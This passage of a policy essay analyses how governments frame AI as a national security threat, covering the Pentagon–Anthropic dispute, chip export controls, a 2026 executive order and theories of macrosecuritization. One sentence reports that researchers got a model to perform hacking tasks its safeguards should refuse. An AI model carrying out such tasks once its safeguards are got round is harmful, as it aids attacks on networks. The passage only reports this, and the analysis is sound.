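That division also affects who takes part. Eleven states outside the organization joined the negotiations, as did several international bodies and 68 representatives of industry and civil society. The EU's delegation included its fundamental rights agency and its data protection supervisor. The explanatory report doesn't mention any defence ministry or military alliance, though national delegations could have included defence officials. As a result, commanders seldom speak to the people who write civilian rules or have to justify their plans to people who work on human rights.

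Stop Killer Robots warned in *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, written during the negotiations, that with both exemptions, neither the EU nor the Council of Europe would set common AI rules for its members' armed forces. Those forces are still subject to the law of war, and governments discuss autonomous weapons in a separate UN group of experts. The group's May 2025 draft text includes a directive to reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

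The European exemptions can't explain the Pentagon's outlook, because the Pentagon answers to Congress. The defence act signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop standards for testing AI models and principles for their ethical use. The act became law three weeks before Hegseth's memo and outranks it. The separation between military and civilian rules probably helps preserve an existing national outlook, more so in Europe than in the United States.

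### When the Pentagon tied its own hands

The Pentagon has restricted itself several times, which an organization that thought only about beating rivals would have little reason to do. Its Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. In 2020, during Trump's first term, the department adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant, among other things, that people should be able to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways.

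Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under Biden, signed a strategy for responsible AI in 2022. According to Courtney, the strategy rejected the idea that a simple ethical review before a purchase would be enough. In February 2023 the Biden administration announced a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024. The declaration urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and be less prone to automation bias.

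These policies are evidence against the view that defence bodies inevitably treat AI as an emergency, but weaker evidence against the claim that such bodies put the nation first. Hicks's strategy called responsible AI a "force multiplier", because soldiers will not use a weapon they can't trust. Even the declaration required little of the United States, since it isn't legally binding and, as Lushenko (2026) notes in *AI, trust, and the war room*, it reinforced existing American policy. Still, a rule that persuades dozens of armies to train their people better makes foreigners safer too, and it came from a government that has a large defence establishment and fully intended to stay ahead. National interest can evidently lead to caution when officials think accidents could lead to defeat.

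Hegseth, by contrast, used the SpaceX speech to redefine responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. He said that the days of "equitable AI" were gone, rejecting one of the five principles by name. He also said that the department would treat barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". This meant that a slow test could count as a risk to operations, whereas Hicks had seen that risk in untested systems.

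The department's mission hadn't changed between the two, but other conditions had, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of the difference. Commercial AI had improved enormously by 2026, and China had been buying more of it for its armed forces. The date of the change is also uncertain. In August 2025, when Hegseth was already in charge, Plumb and Horowitz wrote that the Trump administration had embraced the Pentagon's guardrails. They may have been encouraging officials they hoped to persuade, or the policy may have hardened within a few months under the same secretary.

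### Cautious officers

Political scientists have long thought that officers are less eager than civilians to start a war. Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver studied American disputes from 1816 to 1992. When veterans held a larger share of government positions, the United States was less likely to begin a conflict but escalated further once one had begun, according to PoliSciData. The Nation summarizes a related finding that civilians were more willing to fight for ideological or moral goals, while people with military experience paid more attention to the practical situation.

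Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, compared countries to test whether military officers are more cautious about war than civilian leaders. States under military rule started significantly more conflicts than states under civilian control. Sechser suggests that officers may be cautious because civilian leaders can punish them for failed military ventures, rather than because combat has made them wise. If so, the caution of American officers depends on civilian oversight, and officers in countries with weaker oversight might not share it.

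Civilian control restrains an army when the civilians want restraint. In January 2026, however, the department's civilian head, a former National Guard officer, demanded speed on AI, so obedient officers would have had to move faster than they might have chosen.

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to test what makes them trust AI. The services pick their generals and admirals from these colleges' students. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system that the US Army was using in a hypothetical large war against an equal opponent. Lushenko varied the system's features at random and asked the officers how much they trusted it. The table gives the average effect of some of these changes on trust, measured from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

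| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| The highest level of civilian casualties, instead of two at most | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation, instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy, instead of shared human control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection, instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +0.05 |
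| Use by an adversary such as China, instead of by a friendly country | No clear effect |

Civilian deaths mattered most by a wide margin. The officers also trusted AI more when it was regulated, so they don't seem to think every rule helps the enemy. Who regulated it mattered less than Lushenko's emphasis on international rules suggests. Average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation.

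The experiment can't rule out that officers want AI because China has it, although the result about adversaries seems to count against that idea. Every description had a foreign country using the technology, so Lushenko never measured what officers thought when no other country had it. Every description was also set in a war with an equal opponent. Trusting a system is also different from wanting to buy it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve systems they don't trust. An officer might think a weapon is unreliable and still want it before China gets it.

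The sample was also small. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko surveyed nearly a hundred officers, chosen because he could reach them, and they don't represent the whole military. A month later he gave the survey to almost 500 cadets training to be officers at colleges across the country. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and would accept less accurate systems if these helped the mission. The senior officers' caution may therefore come with age and experience, or the next generation of commanders may be less cautious.

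In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young, university-educated civilians from nine countries. Cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the civilians did. They were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, a difference that hardly affected the civilians. Cadets also tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians tended to agree.

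Military education may have helped, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice identifications right, against 52 percent for the civilians, so they had less reason to change their minds. The civilians had also taken the test three years before the cadets, in 2022. Distrust of machines can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the computer's correct identification of it as a civilian aircraft.

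### Institution, leadership and rivals

The habit of putting the nation first comes largely from institutions, though perhaps more from the state than from its army. Hicks and Hegseth both wanted AI to help American forces win. So do most members of Congress, who have never held a military command. A defence ministry gives this preference a staff, a budget and considerable secrecy. Its officers don't seem to add much recklessness, at least in the United States, where nearly all the survey evidence comes from.

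Leadership probably accounts for most of the change in how much risk the Pentagon says it will accept, but its behaviour may change more slowly. Courtney reports that permission to run new software on military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer, which makes Hegseth's 30-day target for new models hard to meet. Some of that delay is pointless, but some of it is testing, and an impatient secretary may not be able to cut the pointless part without also cutting the testing.

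China's behaviour gives the Pentagon a real reason to want military AI, but doesn't explain how careful the department is at any given time. American officials knew by 2019 about Chinese research on drone swarms and AI for command, yet the department adopted its ethical principles for AI the next year. A sudden Chinese advance could have a much larger effect, since Posen found that civilian leaders take a closer interest in military doctrine when danger rises. They might then demand better-tested weapons or just more weapons, depending on who was in office.

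## What the threat framing lets governments do

Officials who see a rival as a threat can ask for measures they could hardly justify otherwise. Since 2022, American officials have cut China off from advanced chips, forced a leading AI model offline for 19 days, and declared an American company a danger to the military's supply chain. Such measures differ considerably in which adversary officials named, which ordinary rule they set aside, who accepted the change, and whether it lasted. For some, the adversary is hard to identify.

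### Chip exports

The export controls of October 2022 come closest to the textbook case of threat-based securitization. The Biden administration named China as the adversary and said advanced chips were helping it build weapons and monitor its own population. American companies can normally sell commercial goods to foreign civilians, but the new rules covered every buyer in China, civilian or military. The Commerce Department also issued the rules without first inviting public comment, which Congress allows for export controls but not for most regulations.

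Both parties in Congress backed the export controls, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own exports of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia disliked the rules but complied by designing slower chips for the Chinese market. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the rules to cover those chips too.

The controls have lasted, but their content keeps changing. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden's officials issued a rule that extended licensing to most of the world, and Trump's officials dropped it in May. Trump's officials also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and relented in July. That month, in the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump told officials to promote exports of American AI, partly to secure "continued technological dominance". In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the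 more powerful H200, with the government taking a quarter of the proceeds. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted in Hindustan Times, called the policy "incoherent".

Taking a quarter of the proceeds is hard to reconcile with a threat to national survival, because no commission would make up for selling chips that might help China overpower the United States. Trump's officials may have concluded that the danger was smaller than Biden's officials had thought, or that keeping China dependent on American chips was safer.

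### The Manhattan Project proposal

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, again with China as the adversary. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating so that their orders would be filled before civilian ones. These measures would have bypassed ordinary budgeting and competition for scarce goods.

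Congress did not create the programme. One likely reason is that the big American technology companies were already investing so much that they hardly needed federal help to get started. The commission had also assumed that the goal was AGI, and Trump's advisers soon preferred a different goal. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research, using the Energy Department's data and supercomputers. Private companies went on building the leading models. The commission's warning failed as a securitizing move, at least for the measure it proposed, even though most of Congress already accepted that China was a rival.

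### The race as a reason for fewer rules

Politicians and companies also use the race to argue that government should regulate AI less. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that developing AI a month sooner does more for national security than any oversight could. Here the adversary is China, and the ordinary rule at stake is that legislatures can regulate products.

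In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal those laws himself. The argument about China persuaded the House and the White House, but not the Senate or, judging by the polls, most voters.

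Abiri disputes three assumptions behind the argument. The first is that speed gives a country a lasting lead. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules greatly slow innovation. He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. He also cites a review of research on environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The third is that extra speed makes a country safer overall. He disagrees because unregulated models would also give attackers better tools for disinformation and biological weapons.

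His answer about innovation is the weakest of these. Rules slow firms down, because testing takes time and staff, and a company can't sell a model that is still waiting for approval. When the White House considered giving the government up to 90 days with new models before other partners got them, some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). They evidently expected the delay to hurt their business. Small average effects in other industries matter little to a company whose best model will be out of date in four months. Tesla's success also didn't help the older carmakers that had to redesign their engines.

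Abiri's first and last replies are also in some tension. If AI capabilities spread within months, American rules alone won't keep dangerous models from becoming available, because somebody elsewhere will release one.

A 90-day wait before release would use up about three quarters of a country's four-month lead in released models. But the developer could spend those 90 days using the model in its own research and training the next one, so the country's lead in research would shrink by much less. Rules do shorten a lead, but the amount depends on the rule, and people who make the race argument usually treat every rule as if it would eliminate the whole lead.

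### Two limits on Claude

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company held a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy memo required all of the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use".

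The Pentagon's case concerns who decides how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president and Congress makes the laws, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a statement quoted in KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the department said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the department also called the company's limits unnecessary, since the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans and department policy already restricts autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had expected commanders to call them in real time for an exception. If he is right, commanders could have had to wait for the company's answer during a battle.

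The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk for the armed forces even if it does not intend sabotage.

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The Pentagon offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing. Anthropic declined, saying the accompanying "legalese" would let the military disregard the limits.

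The Pentagon is right that elected governments should decide how to fight wars. But its assurance that existing rules were enough is stronger for surveillance than for weapons. Changing the law on surveillance would take Congress, whereas a defence secretary can rewrite the department's policy on autonomous weapons, and Hegseth had just set up a board to waive such policies. On the other hand, an armed force with a dozen suppliers could face different conditions from each, some of them much less sensible than Anthropic's. When a buyer and a seller can't agree, the buyer normally goes elsewhere, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to do so.

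### A law against saboteurs

On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because invoking the Act would have treated a supposed supply-chain risk as essential to national security.

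Anthropic refused. On February 27, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, though the department later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts. The formal designation followed on March 3.

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed one, now Section 3252 of Title 10, after senators became concerned in 2010 that foreign suppliers were leaving military networks open to attack. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic was the first American company to be designated a supply-chain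 risk, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

In this case the adversary was the supplier. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". In the four-page memo that justified the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms and again when it became "increasingly hostile" through the press. The law requires the secretary to find in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Hegseth did so, but Lin found nothing in the record about which measures the department had considered. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and told him "I think we are very close here".

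The critics also used the language of national security. Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the decision "a gift to our adversaries". A group including former CIA director Michael Hayden told lawmakers that the law was meant for companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). They accepted that the country needed protection from foreign enemies but argued that Hegseth had picked the wrong target.

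### Removing Claude

The Treasury, the State Department and several other federal agencies began dropping Claude within days of the decision. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction, while Microsoft concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

The military had more difficulty giving up Claude. It used Claude in the strikes on Iran that began the day after the ban, according to CBS News' sources, and Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, until August 27. A memo of March 6 allowed 180 days instead, and an almost identical memo of April 2 restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) notes that the second memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Lin had temporarily blocked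 the designation under Section 3252 a week before that memo, which may explain the change.

On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by September 1. Many couldn't easily tell where they were using one, because software companies build on each other's products. Hindustan Times reports that several of the largest defence contractors received a letter with the same deadline in mid-July, covering software for weapons and control systems. About a month later they heard that they didn't have to remove the products immediately, though the court cases could change this again.

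The phase-out nevertheless went ahead inside the Pentagon. Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the merits of the dispute, which is an ordinary reason to change suppliers. A week before, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said Anthropic's problems with the administration were over, and Michael had publicly contradicted him. Meanwhile, the NSA was still using Anthropic's Mythos to check the same military networks that the company was said to have endangered.

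### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and violated Section 3252. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company showed with uncontradicted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has it.

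The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other law, a procurement statute, and in April refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorized work. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought they didn't matter under this law.

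Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. She did not think "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk that justified a blacklist (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the statute it was applying doesn't require a bad motive. The judges also considered somewhat different dangers. Lin asked mainly whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the military was already using, and it can't. Katsas was concerned with how the company designs its models. Anthropic does train Claude to refuse some tasks, and it could train the next version to refuse more. But the military tests each new model before approving it, so it would have a chance to detect the change.

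The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic. If motive is irrelevant, a supplier that openly builds limits into its product can qualify as a supply-chain risk without the government having to show that it is hostile. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every contractor, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of defence work, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar the company from working with the rest of the government.

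### Early access and a sudden shutdown

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He begins the order by praising his administration for refusing to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation", then sets up a process that somewhat resembles regulation. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a classified method for measuring models' hacking abilities and to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. Developers of those models could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing them to other trusted partners.

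The order has no clear adversary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it treats AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". Anybody might use an attack vector, so this is closer to the language of risk. But the order's procedure is exceptional. A regulation normally starts as a published draft that people can comment on, and they can challenge the final version in court. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on executive discretion to avoid all of these steps.

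The White House then decided to keep the framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably inspect powerful models before release. But she notes that export rules for encryption have long had public thresholds, such as key length, while the government's own tests stayed classified. She thinks companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. OpenAI, for example, limited GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before releasing it to everyone else. In October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Open-weight models are exempt, according to the Hindustan Times. This exemption is odd if the worry is China, because China's best models are mostly open.

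On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use its new Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so that it would perform hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. The letter reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everybody. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a senior official, speaking anonymously, said the administration had turned to export controls only after spending hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

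Officials disclosed no specific threat, and in effect the letter treated every foreigner as a possible attacker, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department never published the letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic obeyed but said that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. The shutdown ended on July 1, after 19 days, when the company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Those commitments have no announced end date. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations.

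### Beijing's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry also proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to deploying a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. Technology that companies have already made public would be exempt.

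The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse, which again sounds more like managing a risk than fighting an enemy. Rivalry with the United States may still be the main reason, since governments seldom state all their motives in an export rule. The controls would limit the same freedom Washington restricted in 2022, to sell technology abroad without asking first. Beijing at least published its proposal in advance, which the Commerce Department did not do with its June letter. But according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft already binds exporters, who must register the listed technologies beforehand until the final version takes effect. It is too early to know how Chinese companies will respond or how long the controls will last.

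### Which measures needed a threat

Governments could have pursued most of these aims by ordinary means. The table separates what they could have achieved through normal regulation or purchasing from what depended on presenting someone as a threat. The entries are judgements, since nobody can observe what governments would have decided without the threat framing.

| Measure | What ordinary policy could have done | What needed a threat |
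|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Require licences for sales to military buyers | Closing the market to a whole country's civilian buyers |
| Manhattan Project proposal | Fund AI research | A crash programme with priority over civilian orders |
| Ban on state AI laws | Replace state laws with one national law | Probably nothing, though the race made leaving a gap easier to defend |
| Action against Anthropic | End the contract and buy from others | The designation, and the ban on other contractors' use of Claude |
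| Early access to models | Require tests above a published threshold | Secrecy about which models count |
| Shutdown of Fable 5 | Suspend an unsafe product under a published procedure | An unpublished order directed at foreigners |
| China's draft controls | License specified technologies, as with other sensitive goods | Unclear until Beijing settles the list |

For the 2026 entries, the ordinary policies in the middle column were mostly unavailable because Congress had not passed a law for testing or suspending AI models. Biden's executive order had at least required some developers to report their test results, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. When Fable 5 alarmed his officials, they had no regulator to turn to, so they used an export law. The arms-race narrative had helped create this situation by making ordinary rules look like they would benefit China, which left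 national security powers as the main tools for dealing with a dangerous model.

The best argument for those powers is that governments can use them quickly. Writing a regulation can take years, while a model that breaks into networks can do harm in an afternoon. But emergency powers can be public and planned in advance. Aviation regulators, for example, can ground an aircraft within hours, on published grounds, and the manufacturer can challenge the decision afterwards.

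## Protecting the nation and protecting humanity

Most of the measures that governments have justified by citing an AI threat protect one country from another, whereas grounding an unsafe aircraft protects passengers of every nationality. A danger to everybody is harder to deal with because no government is responsible for defending humanity. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his 2023 doctoral thesis on why states so often fail to act on such dangers.

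### Why great powers leave shared dangers alone

Sears argued that, with no world authority to act for humanity, protecting it from a shared danger depends on whether the great powers agree. Macrosecuritization, which treats the danger as a threat to all of humanity, calls for joint restraint, while national securitization calls for getting ahead of a rival. When national securitization prevails, the great powers fear each other more than the shared danger and leave it in place.

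The thesis abstract in the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* gives three conditions that affect which framing wins: the stability of the distribution of power, the influence and interests of the people who promote each framing at home, and leaders' beliefs about the threats.

Sears studied ten cases, three of them in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. States had at least partial success with four: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons and biological weapons. They fell short on atomic control, a ban on nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss, AI and climate change (which Sears counted as two cases).

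These successes suggest that rivalry is less decisive than the thesis implies. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they agreed to ban biological weapons and to limit the spread of nuclear ones. But American leaders, at least, didn't much want biological weapons, and the limits on nuclear weapons mostly restricted countries that had no bomb yet. Perhaps great powers protect humanity when they can do so without giving up much power, and the language they use follows from that. Sears's conditions leave room for interests, but if interests mostly determine what states do, changing the language would achieve less than he hoped.

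For AI in 2026, his conditions mostly favour national securitization. China is closing the gap in models, and companies with much to sell are promoting the race in Washington. The leaders' beliefs are harder to read. Trump told reporters in November that AI "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but he also said at the same press conference that whoever wins it wins.

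### The plan of 1946

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb were among the first to call for putting it under international control. In March 1946 a committee advising the US State Department proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do harmless nuclear work, such as medical research. If one country seized a plant, the others would notice and have time to respond before it could build a weapon.

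Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the United Nations, presented a tougher version on June 14. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). Baruch added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

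Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse, that countries ban and destroy all atomic weapons before working out the controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the Americans still had the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs with no reliable way to find out whether the Soviets were building any.

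In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

This fits Sears's theory quite well, since Baruch talked about saving humanity while both governments protected their own positions. But a better framing might not have saved the plan. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. That post summarizes *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article that builds on Sears's work and describes a trap known as the Collingridge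 dilemma. People disagreed about how dangerous the bomb was while it could still be stopped easily, and by the time most of them recognized the danger, governments had arranged their defences around the bomb.

Superintelligence may be easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect, because nobody has built it and so nobody would have to give it up first. Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, made this point in a 2024 critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner. The question of who would give up the weapon first was the most damaging obstacle in 1946. But the United States has a large lead in chips that it would be reluctant to leave unused, and inspectors would find it harder to recognize a superintelligence project than a uranium plant. Futerman also noted that governments drew up and negotiated the Baruch plan in only about a year, but the plan failed, so that is weak evidence of how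 long a successful agreement would take.

### Why humanity makes a weak "we"

Buzan and Wæver offer a more general reason why speakers can rally people around a nation more easily than around humanity. Nations have rivals, and each clash between two of them strengthens the sense of belonging on both sides, which makes people readier to accept the next warning. Humanity has no outside group to quarrel with, so a speaker who wants to defend it must persuade people to fear a process or a machine, and to trust foreigners whom they may have feared for years.

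Governments can act together against a threat without a human enemy, as they did in 1987 when they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But fairly few companies made these chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and no government expected the chemicals to decide the balance of power.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, link the difficulty of macrosecuritization to how people think about time, since saying that something threatens humanity's existence means saying that humanity's time may run out. In their view, every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far, whereas Sears saw partial success on nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons. How often macrosecuritization is judged to work therefore depends a good deal on what a scholar counts as success.

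### Aschenbrenner and his critics

Futerman used Sears's theory to argue that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* was dangerous as well as mistaken. Aschenbrenner presented his essay as a forecast, but Futerman thought it would help bring about the events it predicted by persuading officials that the nation's survival depended on getting to superintelligence first.

Part of the evidence was a count of Aschenbrenner's words. He used "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. He used "existential" 7 times, including three times for an "existential race" with China and only once clearly for the danger that AI poses to humanity. These counts show where his emphasis lay, but he also wrote at length about how people might lose control of superintelligence, and he wanted a lead over China partly to have time to prevent that.

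Futerman doubted that the United States could ever use a lead in that way. Officials who had told Congress that the country's survival depended on speed would find it hard to announce a six-month delay for safety. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders knew that Germany would not get a bomb, and the scientists who then wanted restraint lost influence. The objection is strong because Aschenbrenner's plan requires the same officials to believe in the race and then stop racing at the right moment.

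Later private spending has undermined another of Futerman's arguments. He suggested that AGI might cost so much that only a government that saw it as a matter of survival would fund it. In that case, without national securitization, AGI would arrive later and a pause would require little sacrifice. But private companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars without a government project, so funding no longer depends on convincing the US government of a threat.

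Readers raised several objections. One disputed Futerman's claim that national securitization is "definitionally" dangerous. Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure includes failing to reduce the danger, but the reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman agreed that the wording was poor. Showing that national securitization *causes* the failure takes evidence, and Futerman relied on Sears's cases for this.

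Another reader accepted that Aschenbrenner had overlooked the option of treating AGI as a threat to humanity, but thought his recommendations were still more likely to be right, since overlooking an alternative doesn't make it better. A third asked what was left if neither macrosecuritization nor a pause was politically possible, and suggested that national security officials might then be the only people with enough influence over Republicans to get any safety measures adopted. Futerman replied that standards, tests and legal duties could continue without either kind of securitization, and that treating AI as a national emergency would put them at risk.

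The events of 2026 support both sides of that exchange. Security officials got the Trump administration to examine powerful models before release, but they did it through a secret framework, and the Pentagon blacklisted a company that wanted more caution about weapons.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety used the kind of language Futerman preferred. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" for AI. For instance, no system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That September, in Venice, participants called AI safety a global public good and urged governments to prepare together for emergencies. They treated uncontrolled AI as the problem and named no enemy country. Aschenbrenner also feared uncontrolled AI, but he thought a democratic lead was the best protection against it.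 The scientists could leave open the question of who should be ahead because they didn't have to run an army or win an election.

### Measures that serve both aims

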